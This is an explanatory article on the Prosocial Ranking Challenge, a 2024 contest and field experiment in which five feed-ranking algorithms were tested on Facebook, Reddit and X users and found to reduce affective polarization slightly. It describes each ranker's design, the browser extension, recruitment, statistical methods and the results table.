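# The Prosocial Ranking Challenge: a contest and field experiment on social media ranking algorithms

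## Why the contest was held and how it was run

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was a contest and field experiment on the algorithms that order social media feeds. Jonathan Stray of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), an AI safety centre at the University of California, Berkeley, led it with colleagues in computer science, economics and political science. In 2024 they invited outside teams to submit better ways of ranking posts. They tested three of the entries and two algorithms they chose themselves on people who used Facebook, Reddit and X (formerly Twitter) around that year's US presidential election. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) found in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* that the five algorithms taken together reduced an index of affective polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations, a small change. Time spent fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit and rose slightly on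 X.

Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other one. It differs from disagreement about policy, since two people can want the same tax rate and still loathe each other's parties. Researchers often measure it with a feeling thermometer, a survey question on which people rate their warmth toward a group from 0 to 100 degrees. Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55. To compare results from different scales, researchers express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people's answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.03 SD would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 51st percentile.

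Stray and colleagues regard political conflict as a normal part of democracy, but they worry about it hardening into loyalty to one side and hostility to the other. They connect this division with lower social trust and weaker support for democratic norms, though they acknowledge that other scholars find little evidence linking it to undemocratic attitudes or violence. Most of the algorithms they tested promote bridging content, meaning content that people on both sides of a divide value, or that has qualities thought to help them understand each other, such as curiosity or compassion.

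### Engagement and the alignment problem

A ranking algorithm, or ranker, is a program that takes a set of posts and decides their order. Nobody reads everything on offer, so the order largely settles what people see. Platforms mostly rank by predicted engagement, that is, by the things users do that a platform can count: clicks, likes, comments, shares, time spent. In simplified form, the platform's models estimate the probability that a given user will take each of these actions on a given post, and the ranker sorts the posts by a weighted sum:

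score = w₁ · P(like) + w₂ · P(reply) + w₃ · P(share) + …

The company sets the weights, and so decides how many likes one reply is worth.

Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, define engagement as behaviour in the ordinary use of a platform that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. Some companies also ask users directly what they value. Facebook, for example, has surveyed people on whether particular posts were worth their time. But few users answer surveys, while everyone who scrolls produces behavioural data, so companies have many orders of magnitude more of it. However, engagement correlates only loosely with value, since people click on headlines that disappoint them and reply to posts that infuriate them. The correlation can weaken further once a company optimises for engagement, an effect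 known as Goodhart's law. Similarly, exam scores become a worse measure of learning once teachers teach to the test.

Clickbait was an early example. According to *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021), the builders of early recommender systems (software that selects items for each user) often optimised for clicks, which rewarded attention-grabbing titles. Engineers at Yahoo and Facebook introduced dwell time, the time a reader spends on a page before coming back. Companies later trained classifiers on examples that people had labelled as clickbait, which worked better than the hand-made metrics. Stray and his co-authors object that this approach is reactive. A company notices a problem, often after it has spread, then builds a detector for it and adjusts the ranking. The fix may create new problems, as when a move from clicks to time in the app reduces clickbait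 but encourages addiction. Designers also fix only the problems they happen to notice.

In a 2021 paper, Stray and colleagues treat this as a problem of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act on the values of the people they serve. They define the recommender alignment problem as fitting recommendations to the goals of users, system designers and society as a whole. A ranker that maximises engagement does what its builders specified, so the fault lies in the specification. There is no agreed replacement, though. The 2021 paper concedes that recommenders have no single definition of value to follow, and Stray and colleagues' 2022 synthesis describes the evidence on social media and polarization as mixed.

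Some of the best evidence on how far engagement differs from what users value comes from Twitter (now X). In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the platform's engagement-based timeline with a reverse-chronological one. Tweets in the engagement timeline were more partisan and more hostile to the other side (both by 0.24 SD), and they made users feel worse about their political opponents (by 0.17 SD). But when asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, users rated the engagement timeline's tweets slightly higher (by 0.06 SD), so engagement does partly reflect what people want.

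Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) also studied X, comparing its feeds with users' own values in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American X users, who each completed a questionnaire on 19 basic values, including humility and hedonism. A browser extension collected two feeds from every participant: "Following", which shows posts from accounts they chose to follow, and "For You", which X's algorithm fills. According to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the team scored the posts against the same 19 values. Posts from followed accounts tended to reflect the values users said they held. The algorithm, however, was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with those values than posts that matched them.

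Epstein attributes the effect to replies. They made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but people often replied to posts that clashed with their values, and X's ranker seems to have given replies heavy weight. The pattern was stronger among Democrats, and Epstein declined to guess why. The researchers inferred this feedback loop from correlations and did not change anyone's feed to test it. But Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed that the site had once favoured replies and that its reply predictor was the largest source of "ragebait". Bier added that X had since multiplied the predictor's weight by 15 for posts from friends, which cut ragebait about tenfold. X again acted after the problem had spread, but if Bier is right, the effect that Epstein's team measured in 2024 may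 now be much smaller.

### Why outsiders could rarely run a test

By 2024 researchers had many ideas for better ranking algorithms, but as the organisers wrote in their call for entries, the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024), such ideas are hard to test for anyone who does not work at a platform. Only the company can change a platform's ranking for everyone, and it need not publish the results. Facebook changed several of its systems in 2017 and 2018 to favour "meaningful social interactions", a stand-in for well-being, but Stray and colleagues noted in 2021 that no information on the outcome had appeared. Academics working with Meta did run large experiments on Facebook and Instagram, but many ranking designs that platforms did not offer went untested.

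A browser extension can change the feed on the user's own computer without the platform's permission, but it is expensive to build. In *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update*, from late 2024, the team put the cost of the software at more than $400,000 and the cost of the whole project at almost $1 million. Few academic groups could spend that on a single idea. A contest let many groups share one experimental setup, and it made their rankers directly comparable because all would be tested with the same surveys and control group. Stray and colleagues modeled the contest on "megastudies", in which researchers test many treatments side by side. One they cite compared 25 ways of reducing partisan animosity and antidemocratic attitudes.

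### The two rounds

CHAI published the call on 18 January 2024. Almost any person or team could enter. A ranker would receive a list of posts with their text, authors and engagement counts, but no images, and return them in a new order. It could also drop posts or add new ones. The organisers suggested in the challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions* that adding posts might be the most powerful strategy. Every entry had to work on all three platforms.

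For the first round, which closed on 15 April after an extension, teams submitted a prototype and a written account of how it worked, which outcome it was meant to change and why the change was worth testing. The prototype could run on the team's own server with no time limit and call outside services such as GPT-4. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Notes from today's info session*, the organisers wanted it mainly as proof that the idea could be implemented and that the team could do it. They also advised entrants to make as big a change as possible without driving users off the platform. Rankers needed to handle only English because the experiment would recruit only in the United States.

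Up to ten finalists would then have one month, until 1 June, to turn the prototype into production software. The ranker now had to run on the project's servers without sending participants' data to outside services, and to respond within 100 milliseconds, a limit the organisers later raised to 500.

The judges had three criteria. Scientific merit meant a plausible theory of how different posts would change what people know, how they feel or how they treat each other, plus some reason to expect an effect large enough to detect. Desirability meant that the change seemed to be an improvement on current designs. The technical criterion covered speed, security and conformity with the specification. The organisers also required that a ranker not make people want to quit the study, because if more participants left one randomly assigned group than another, the groups would no longer be comparable.

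The requirement for a detectable effect was hard to meet. The Center for Human-Compatible AI planned on about 1,500 people per arm, which it expected to give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. The effect the team later measured for all five rankers together was just over a quarter of that size.

In the call, the organisers named eleven judges from US universities, in fields including political science, psychology, computer science and peace studies. The panel had grown to fifteen by the time of the results paper. Several judges had worked on these questions for years. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT had written both of the alignment papers with Stray, and Michael Bernstein of Stanford, who joined later, is the senior author of the Epstein study. Under the rules, entries were anonymous and judges would sit out any entry on which they had a conflict of interest. The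 recusal rule applied to at least one judge, Magdalena Wojcieszak of UC Davis, who was also a member of a team whose entry won a place in the experiment. Anonymity probably gives limited protection because people in a field this small know each other's work, so impartial judging relied heavily on the recusals.

The contest received 21 entries. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team announced eight finalists in May, but two accounts from one finalist's side give the number as nine (Nickels, 2024, *ADM+S researchers finalists in UC Berkeley Prosocial Ranking Challenge*; QUT GenAI Lab, *GenAI Lab team makes the finals of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge*).

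The most common approach was bridging. Martin Saveski, Luke Thorburn and colleagues proposed replacing political posts that appeal to one side with posts likely to appeal to both. The Australian team that Nickels describes had a language model imitate people with different politics, ranked the feed for each imagined reader and then combined the rankings. A third team, at Indiana University, scored posts by the emotions they evoke and the political range of the people who engage with them, according to CNetS, the university's research centre. Other finalists mainly moved moral outrage, toxicity or links to unreliable news sites down the feed. Jana Lasser's entry would also warn users against scrolling further when good content ran out. Wojcieszak's team wanted to add credible news matched to each user's interests. Siddarth Srinivasan and colleagues proposed showing people views they probably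 reject, expressed by sources they usually trust, and views they probably accept, expressed by sources they usually distrust.

### Prizes and the choice of five algorithms

The contest offered $60,000 in prize money. Up to ten finalists would each receive $1,000, and those who delivered working code to specification would share the remaining $50,000, whether or not the organisers tested their rankers. The organisers also offered to pay for testing up to five winning rankers, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 each, mostly to recruit and pay participants.

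The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team ended up with three winners. The number had always depended on how many participants they could recruit, and getting one person to install the extension cost about $50, rather than the $20 they had budgeted. The winners were the Saveski and Thorburn entry (called *Diverse Approval* in the results paper), the Srinivasan entry (*Challenging Stereotypes*) and the news entry (*Add News*). The results paper lists Stray among the people who implemented *Add News*.

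Stray and his colleagues chose the other two arms outside the contest. Both use classifiers from Perspective API, a comment-scoring service built by Jigsaw, a unit of Google. *Uprank Bridging* moves posts and comments with bridging qualities up the feed, and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also moves hostile ones down. The project's FAQ refers to five winners, but only three of the five algorithms came from the contest. Stray and colleagues give two reasons for their choice: the Jigsaw rankers are simple, since they only reorder existing content, and other researchers have widely used similar classifiers. The first reason has some merit. All three contest winners insert new posts, so without the Jigsaw arms the experiment would not have tested reordering alone.

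Jigsaw partly funded those two arms, and two of its staff, Beth Goldberg and Tin Acosta, are co-authors of the results paper. The paper discloses the funding and declares no competing interests. The project's other funders were the DALHAP Foundation, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Project Liberty, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Reset.Tech and two individuals, Dan McCormick and Justin Kosselyn. The team says none of the money came with conditions.

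The experiment also had two safeguards against a funder's influence on the results. A random number generator assigned participants to arms, and Beknazar-Yuzbashev submitted the list of outcomes to a trial registry (*Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2024) on 29 August 2024, about a week before the Jigsaw arms began. The registry published the entry on 12 September, when those arms were already running. Neither safeguard addresses the decision to include the Jigsaw arms, which were added without the peer review that the contest entries went through. Anyone who wants to repeat those arms will need other classifiers after 31 December 2026, when Perspective API is due to shut down (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*).

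## How the browser extension and the five ranking algorithms worked

When someone opens Facebook, Reddit or X in a browser, code on the page requests posts from the platform's server and displays them. The experiment's Chrome extension intercepted this process. It requested a first batch of posts, sent their text to the project's own server, and passed the altered list it received to the page, which displayed it like any other feed. Many research extensions instead edit the HTML after the page has drawn the feed. Piccardi and Bernstein (2024) cover both methods in a practical guide to such experiments. Stray and colleagues preferred interception because it does not depend on the page's HTML, and code that does breaks easily when a site changes. Their extension could also add posts, which earlier ones could not.

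On Reddit and X, the first batch held 50 posts. Facebook releases posts only in groups of five, and waiting for 50 would have left users with an empty page, so the extension fetched 10 first and then another 35 in the background. The software could not move posts between batches, so a post that Facebook had placed eleventh could not reach the top ten. Users who scrolled past these first posts saw the platform's ordinary feed.

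The rankers could process only text, so the server left photos and videos without captions in place and arranged the other posts around them. Where a platform supplied a written description of an image (on Facebook, AI often writes these), the extension added it to the post's text. Advertisements also stayed in place. The team gives no reason for this, but it means that a change in the time people spent on a platform is unlikely to come from their seeing fewer ads.

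Ranking takes time, and people may use a slow site less regardless of what it shows them. The server therefore waited 500 milliseconds before returning any feed, including the control group's, which it returned in the original order. The total delay was about one to two seconds on most platforms because the extension first had to fetch the batch of posts. To keep people from uninstalling the extension immediately, the team raised the added lag gradually from zero to 1,200 milliseconds over each participant's first two weeks. No ranker altered the feed during that time, so those weeks also provided baseline data. Using the same delay for every arm makes the arms comparable with one another, but everyone, including the control group, was using a slower site than usual.

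The ban on sending participants' data to outside services also affected how the rankers were designed. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Background Processes*, a separate program could collect public posts from the internet and write them to a ranker's database, but it could not read anything there, so it could not leak what participants had seen. A large outside model such as GPT-4o could assess public posts in advance, while smaller models on the project's server had to process the participant's own feed within half a second. Two of the contest winners, *Diverse Approval* and *Challenging Stereotypes*, divide the work this way.

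The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants' phones showed the usual feeds. A ranker that only reorders posts is also limited to those the platform has already selected. If Facebook picks 45 angry posts, such a ranker can at best put the least angry ones first.

| Ranker | What it did | Where it ran | Start (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Uprank Bridging* | Reordered posts and comments | Any page with ranked posts or comments | 6 September |
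| *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* | Reordered posts and comments | Any page with ranked posts or comments | 6 September |
| *Diverse Approval* | Replaced posts on political and social issues, with a minimum of 15% of the feed | Main feed only | 5 October; Facebook 21 October |
| *Challenging Stereotypes* | Replaced the most political 20% of posts | Main feed only | 6 October; Facebook 21 October |
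| *Add News* | Inserted news posts, up to 15% of the feed | Main feed only | 5 October; Facebook 21 October |

The team had planned to start every arm on the same day, but the software was late. By the election on 5 November, the two Jigsaw rankers had been running for two months, while the contest's winning rankers had been changing Facebook feeds for only fifteen days. Differences between arms before the election may therefore partly reflect how long people had used each ranker. The organisers also acknowledge in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that the rankers did not really go through a cycle of user testing.

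### The two Perspective API rankers

*Uprank Bridging* scores each post or comment on six qualities and sorts by the plain average:

bridging = (reasoning + personal story + affinity + compassion + respect + curiosity) / 6

Affinity means referring to interests or outlooks the writer shares with someone else. Curiosity means trying to clarify something or asking a follow-up question. Each score runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how likely a reader is to see that quality in the text. Jigsaw trained its classifiers on comments that several people had tagged. If six out of ten people called a comment constructive, its label was 0.6.

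The theory is that platforms have concentrated on suppressing bad content and could do more by ranking good content higher. Saltz, Jalan and Acosta (2024), in *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect*, tested this for Jigsaw on 460 American news readers. Each reader saw ten comments on a political opinion piece and ten on a restaurant guide, either in the newspaper's own order or chosen for constructiveness (defined the same way as the ranker's "reasoning" attribute), curiosity or personal stories. Readers found the constructive and the curious comments on the political piece more trustworthy, at about 2.3 on a four-point scale against 1.9 for the newspaper's order. Personal stories made no significant difference there, yet the ranker weights them as heavily as reasoning. The study also measured impressions of a comment section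 after a minute or two of reading, which are quite different from feelings about a political party after months of use.

A classifier's scores depend heavily on the people who labelled its training data. *Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues, 2024) describes how seven American raters labelled 11,973 comments posted on news sites between 2015 and 2017. The raters met weekly to argue over hard cases, and they agreed with one another more than isolated crowd workers had. For curiosity, agreement rose from 0.19 to 0.63 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But none of the raters placed themselves at or to the right of the political centre, and one found it hard to stay unbiased about far-right politics. Classifiers trained on their judgments might therefore score liberal and conservative speech differently, which would be a serious flaw in a tool meant to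 bring the two sides together.

The raters also judged each comment without seeing what came before it. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of the service's older toxicity scores. A text gets the same score whoever wrote it and whomever it addresses, so the classifier can label a reply hateful even when it condemns hate speech. The paper adds that the scores do not correspond to any real quantity, such as how severe an insult is. If the same is true of the bridging scores, equal weights do not give the attributes equal influence, because an attribute whose scores vary widely will move posts more than one whose scores cluster together.

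The preregistered design included a classifier for "nuance", but Stray and colleagues removed it because it mostly detected long comments, a fault they blame on poor training data. Testing had not revealed the problem. Nuance reached an AUC of 0.88, slightly better than reasoning at 0.87. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random comment with the quality above a random comment without it. The test comments may have had the same link between nuance and length as the training comments. Promoting long comments would probably also have annoyed people, since many readers in the study by Saltz and colleagues disliked them. The results paper still mentions nuance in its main text as one of the qualities the rankers promoted.

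*Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* starts from the same average and subtracts two others:

score = bridging − ½ persuasion − ½ toxicity

The term the team calls "persuasion" is the average of fearmongering, stereotyping and a third number, which is itself the average of scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation (portraying people as inferior or as not belonging). The last three scores rose and fell together, so counting each in full would have penalised much the same thing three times. The toxicity term averages toxicity, identity attack, insult and threat. The resulting weights are +1/6 for each of the six bridging qualities, −1/6 each for fearmongering and stereotyping, −1/18 each for scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation, and −1/8 each for the four toxicity attributes. The team had planned to use more classifiers but dropped several, including profanity and flirtation, which flagged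 too many constructive posts.

Suppose a feed contains two posts. In the first, a man explains line by line how a hospital overcharged his mother, then calls its managers parasites and says that people like them always rob the sick. In the second, a woman thanks the volunteers at a local clinic and asks when it opens on Saturdays.

| | Hospital post | Clinic post |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, personal story, affinity | 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 |
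| Compassion, respect, curiosity | 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.3 |
| **Bridging average** | **0.45** | **0.35** |
| Fearmongering, stereotyping | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.1 |
| Scapegoating, moral outrage, alienation | 0.6, 0.9, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
| **Persuasion average** | **0.50** | **0.10** |
| Toxicity, identity attack, insult, threat | 0.5, 0.1, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
| **Toxicity average** | **0.30** | **0.10** |
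| **Score with both penalties** | **0.45 − 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.05** | **0.35 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.25** |

*Uprank Bridging* puts the hospital post first, by 0.45 to 0.35. The other ranker puts the clinic post first, by 0.25 to 0.05. Moral outrage alone would not have reversed the order, since an outrage score of 0.9 lowers the hospital post's total by only 0.05. The insults and sweeping claims that often accompany outrage lower it far more, so a furious post that insults nobody could still rank high.

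Neither formula includes the platform's estimate of what the user would like. Stray and colleagues report that both rankers moved posts by about 30% of the batch on average, or 15 places in a batch of 50, while a random shuffle would move them by about 17. Little of the platform's order can have survived, so its predictions about the user mainly affected which posts were in the batch.

### Diverse Approval

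Saveski, Thorburn and their colleagues reasoned that if both sides value a post, its author probably wrote it with both sides in mind, and that such posts give opponents something in common. X's Community Notes uses a similar principle by showing user-written corrections that people who usually disagree have rated helpful. Unlike Community Notes, which uses real ratings, *Diverse Approval* had to predict them.

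The team regularly gathered recent posts from news outlets with little political slant, civil society groups, state governors and members of Congress. In late 2024 the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reported using 1,130 Facebook pages, 1,620 X accounts and 29 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) as sources. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated each post from 1 to 5 on how valuable, interesting and engaging it would be to an average Republican and, separately, to an average Democrat. A post qualified if both ratings were at least 3, and the lower rating determined its priority. A post rated 5 and 2 therefore failed, while one rated 3 and 4 passed with a score of 3. Averaging the ratings would have given both posts 3.5, without distinguishing partisan appeal from broad appeal.

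The team did not systematically validate these ratings, which is the ranker's weakest point. A language model's ratings may reflect a stereotype of the average Republican, and nobody knows how many of the chosen posts real Republicans would have liked. The organisers' late-2024 update had described a model trained on past engagement data, but according to the results paper, the ranker prompted GPT-4o-mini instead.

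A smaller model decided which posts in the participant's own feed were civic, meaning about political or social issues. The team trained it on 31,359 labelled posts from Milli's study of X. It classified 89.3% of similar posts correctly, but most posts are not civic, so that figure overstates how well it identified civic ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged posts that are civic with the share of civic posts it finds, was 0.73. If the two kinds of error were equally common, it missed about a quarter of civic posts, and about a quarter of the posts it flagged were not civic. It may have done worse on Facebook and Reddit, since its labelled examples came only from X.

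The ranker replaced each civic post in place. If civic posts made up less than 15% of the batch, it inserted more at random positions, though most feeds already had enough.

The developers also kept adjusting the ranker while the experiment ran. They raised the minimum to 20% on 12 October and lowered it again nine days later. On 26 October they added news sources with a wider range of political slants. After the election they cut the maximum age of inserted posts from five days to one, and on 14 November they began to filter out local politics. Until 21 October, a bug prevented the ranker from working on twitter.com, although it worked on x.com. Any effect measured for this arm is therefore an average over several versions of the ranker.

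### Challenging Stereotypes

Partisans tend to think the other side is more extreme and more uniform than it is. They also overestimate how extreme and undemocratic the other side thinks they are, and they expect their own side to punish them for listening to opponents. Srinivasan and colleagues wanted to correct these beliefs by showing people counterexamples, including some from "surprising validators", trusted sources who take unexpected positions.

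The team asked ChatGPT and Claude to suggest sources, added more from X, and dropped those that rarely produced suitable posts. This left 139 Facebook pages and groups, 413 X accounts and 95 subreddits. GPT-4o then rated each new post on how far it challenged political stereotypes. The instructions included examples such as Texas producing more solar energy than California, or a prominent conservative supporting a Democratic politician.

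A second, personal score compared the participant's survey answers on nine political issues with the positions of the post and its source. It was high when the participant would agree with the source but only partly with the post, or the reverse. The ranker used whichever score was higher. The personal score could not exceed about 0.9, while the first score could reach 1, so posts that challenged stereotypes in general took priority. The winning proposal had a different emphasis. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge had announced it as a way to match sources and views to each user.

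When a participant opened a feed, a fast classifier picked out the most political 20% of posts (ten in a batch of 50), and the ranker replaced them with posts that alternated between liberal-leaning and conservative-leaning. Because the classifier always picked 20%, even someone whose feed contained almost no politics would have had ten posts replaced with political ones.

GPT-4o also screened out outrage bait, conspiracy theories, gloomy posts and strongly partisan ones. People in this arm saw calmer political content as well as more surprising content, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two changes. The process that rated new posts broke down around 12 January 2025, and the team repaired it on 28 January. In the meantime, the ranker served posts more than three days old, which it would normally have discarded. The final survey ran from 10 to 20 January, so many people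 probably answered it while their feeds contained these old posts.

### Add News

*Add News* was the only one of the five not designed to reduce polarization. Its designers wanted to expose people to more factual news so that they would know more about public affairs, hold more accurate beliefs and take more interest in politics. They selected 95 outlets that the rating organisations NewsGuard and Ad Fontes both consider reliable, though the organisers' earlier update gave the number as 245. A quarter of the posts came from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones.

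To match the news to each person's interests, the ranker took a random sample of 50 posts that the platform had recently shown them. A language model converted these posts and the available news posts into lists of numbers, which are closer together when the texts are about similar things. For each of the 50 posts, the ranker found the five closest news posts. It then counted how often each news post appeared among these matches and queued the 50 most frequent. Someone whose feed was full of baseball and interest rates would mostly get news about those topics.

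The team relied on the mix of outlets for political balance, but this matching did not preserve that balance. A person whose feed focused on topics that right-leaning outlets cover heavily could have received mostly right-leaning news. The ranker removed no posts, and the team capped the added posts at 15% of what a person saw in a day.

The program that collected news from Facebook stopped around the week of 29 October, about eight days after the ranker started running on Facebook. The ranker measured a post's freshness against the newest post collected rather than the current time, so it could keep showing old news. This happened in the last week before the election, when news went out of date fastest and participants were answering the second survey.

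## Who took part and how their attitudes changed

To find participants, Stray and colleagues hired more than a dozen market research firms, which offered a short screening survey to as many people as possible. To qualify, people had to use at least one of the three platforms, have Chrome on a laptop or desktop, and do at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer. Those who kept the extension for five months would earn $10 for two later surveys and have a chance of winning $500.

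| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Started the screening survey | 255,449 |
| Qualified | 90,700 |
| Installed the extension | 17,095 |
| Completed the baseline survey | 16,823 |
| Also kept the extension for at least a week | 9,386 |
| Answered the midline survey (29 October to 5 November 2024) | 5,700 |
| Answered the endline survey (10 to 20 January 2025) | 3,739 |

Recruitment cost more than $400,000, and over 80% of that was spent on finding people rather than paying them for surveys. The team believes it used up most of the market research industry's capacity for a few weeks, so more money would not have sped up recruitment. It also suspects that many people removed the extension immediately because they did not understand when they would be paid.

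The paper reports a sample of 9,386 people, but its survey results are based on the 53%, about 5,000 people, who answered at least one follow-up survey. Change can't be measured for people who answered only the baseline survey. The 5,700 midline responses exceed the number of people in the sample who answered a follow-up, so they must include some from outside the sample. In late 2024 the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reported a midline response rate of 77%, but it counted only people who had used the extension since the start of October. A bug probably also reduced the number of responses, because until the morning of 4 November, the day before the election, the software emailed the survey to only a third of participants.

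The sample was 65% white and 53% female, and 43% had a college degree. The sample was well to the left of the country, since 62% were Democrats or leaned Democrat. About half spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media.

### Random assignment and dropout

The extension assigned two-sevenths of participants to the control group and one-seventh to each ranker. The treated and control groups had similar demographics at the start, but unequal dropout could still have distorted the results. For example, if *Add News* had led the most partisan participants to quit, that group would have looked less polarized even if nobody had changed their mind.

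Stray and colleagues found no sign of unequal dropout. In the control group, 53.4% answered a follow-up survey, and the rate among treated participants was 0.3 percentage points higher. No arm differed from the control group by more than 2.2 points, which is within the range of chance. The team also combined party, income, education, baseline polarization and other traits into a score predicting who would answer, and it predicted responses about equally well in both groups. These results are good evidence against unequal dropout, though the people who answered could still have differed between groups in ways nobody measured.

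The paper also states that people who dropped out did not differ from those who stayed. This is doubtful, because the same score helped predict who answered. The comparison between arms can still be valid, but the results may not apply to people like those who dropped out.

### Comparing changes over time

The team estimated effects by difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed. Suppose the average gap between people's warmth toward the two parties rises from 42 to 45 degrees in the control group as the election approaches, and from 41 to 42.5 in a treated group. The gap grew by 3 degrees in the control group and 1.5 in the treated group, so the estimated effect is −1.5 degrees. Comparing only the final figures would give −2.5, which includes a one-degree difference that existed before the ranker was introduced.

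In symbols, the model for the answer Y of person i in survey t is

Y_it = α_i + δ_t + β · D_it + ε_it

Here α_i is the person's usual level, δ_t is the change everyone experienced by that survey, D_it is 1 if a new ranker had started working on the person's feed and 0 otherwise, β is the effect, and ε_it is noise. The method assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the rankers, which is reasonable when people are assigned to the groups at random.

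Nobody answered a survey after six months of treatment, although Stray and colleagues describe a six-month experiment. By the endline survey, the two Jigsaw rankers had been running for just over four months and the contest winners for about three. The model also estimates a single β for both follow-up surveys, and the midline survey probably has more weight in that estimate because more people answered it. At the midline, the contest winners had been running for a month at most.

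This matters because the team argues that users adjust to a new algorithm within about three months, and that the experiment therefore probably measured lasting effects. The argument would be more convincing if the paper reported the endline results separately, because without them readers can't tell whether the effect was growing or fading.

### The pooled results

The main estimates compare everyone who had any of the five rankers, pooled together, with the control group. The polarization index combines the thermometer gap with a similar gap in how comfortable people are having friends from each party. The Neely index comes from an existing survey of social media experiences. It measures whether, on each platform in the past two weeks, people had a meaningful connection, learned something useful, had an experience that affected them negatively, or saw content they considered bad for the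 world. A lower score means a worse experience.

The standard error in the table measures how much an estimate would vary by chance. The p-value, calculated here from the estimate and its standard error, is the probability of a result at least this large if the rankers had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

| Outcome | Pooled effect (SD) | Standard error | p-value |
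|---|---|---|---|
| Affective polarization | −0.027 | 0.012 | 0.02 |
| Neely index | −0.038 | 0.012 | 0.002 |
| Social trust | +0.062 | 0.029 | 0.03 |
| Empathy for the other party | +0.012 | 0.028 | 0.67 |
| Well-being | −0.003 | 0.019 | 0.87 |
| News knowledge | −0.024 | 0.046 | 0.60 |
| Support for partisan violence | +0.020 | 0.018 | 0.27 |
| Belief that the other party supports violence | +0.018 | 0.027 | 0.50 |

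On the thermometer alone, the gap between the parties shrank by 1.48 degrees from an average of about 40, with a standard error of 0.786, which is significant only at the 10% level. Stray and colleagues compare this to undoing two and a half years of rising polarization, at about 0.6 degrees a year. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 3 degrees to a very slight rise, so the change could amount to undoing anywhere from five years of polarization to none.

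About half of the improvement in the index came from participants' warmer feelings toward the other party (+0.025 SD), and the rest came from cooler feelings toward their own party (−0.028 SD). Neither change is statistically significant by itself.

The figure of 0.027 probably understates the effect in standard deviations. The thermometer gap fell by 0.042 standard deviations and the friendship gap by 0.034, both more than the index that combines them. The index appears to be a plain average of standardized answers. Such an average varies less than the individual answers, so one unit on the index is more than one standard deviation. Rescaling would put the effect at around 0.04 standard deviations, which is still small.

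The paper reports that social trust rose by 1.7 points but does not state whether the team reversed the survey's scale before calculating the change. The scale ran from 0 for "Most people can be trusted" to 100 for "You can't be too careful", so a higher answer meant less trust. The team presumably reversed it, but if it did not, the reported rise means that trust fell.

Some of the null results rule out more than others. The well-being estimate rules out a change of more than about 0.04 SD in either direction, but the news quiz could have missed an effect of nearly 0.1 SD. The quiz had only five recent headlines, two or three of which the team had altered to make them false, such as one saying that Kamala Harris had vowed to ban fracking. The team also put single questions into people's feeds each week, including the only measure of anger, sadness or disgust at the feed. It found no effects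 on these questions, but it had so few answers that it could have detected only very large ones.

### Differences between the rankers

| Ranker | Polarization, SD (standard error) | Neely index, SD (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| *Uprank Bridging* | −0.015 (0.019) | −0.025 (0.019) |
| *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* | −0.042 (0.017) | −0.016 (0.019) |
| *Diverse Approval* | −0.011 (0.018) | −0.010 (0.018) |
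| *Challenging Stereotypes* | −0.020 (0.019) | −0.064 (0.017) |
| *Add News* | −0.044 (0.017) | −0.068 (0.018) |

The results do not show that the two rankers with a significant effect on polarization work better than the three whose effects were not significant. The largest difference between any two rankers' effects on polarization, that between *Add News* and *Diverse Approval*, is 0.033, with a standard error of roughly 0.02. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge acknowledges that it lacked the statistical power to distinguish the rankers.

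The difference between the two Jigsaw arms is only 0.027 SD, which is too uncertain to show that demoting hostile posts matters. Stray and colleagues note that the arms are statistically indistinguishable, but still suggest that demoting hostile posts may be an important part of reducing polarization. *Upranking Civility*, an entry in the Prosocial Design Network's library of design ideas, correctly describes the evidence on *Uprank Bridging* as a single null result, but also suggests that promoting civil posts may not be enough without demoting hostile ones.

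The rankers differ more clearly in their Neely results. *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes* account for most of the decline, and *Add News* scored 0.058 SD lower than *Diverse Approval*, nearly three times the standard error of that difference. The team suggests that news can be depressing, that having one's preconceptions challenged can be unpleasant, and that these rankers replaced posts people valued with posts from accounts they did not follow. The last explanation cannot apply to *Add News*, which removed no posts, and the Neely score for *Diverse Approval* barely changed even though that ranker did replace political posts.

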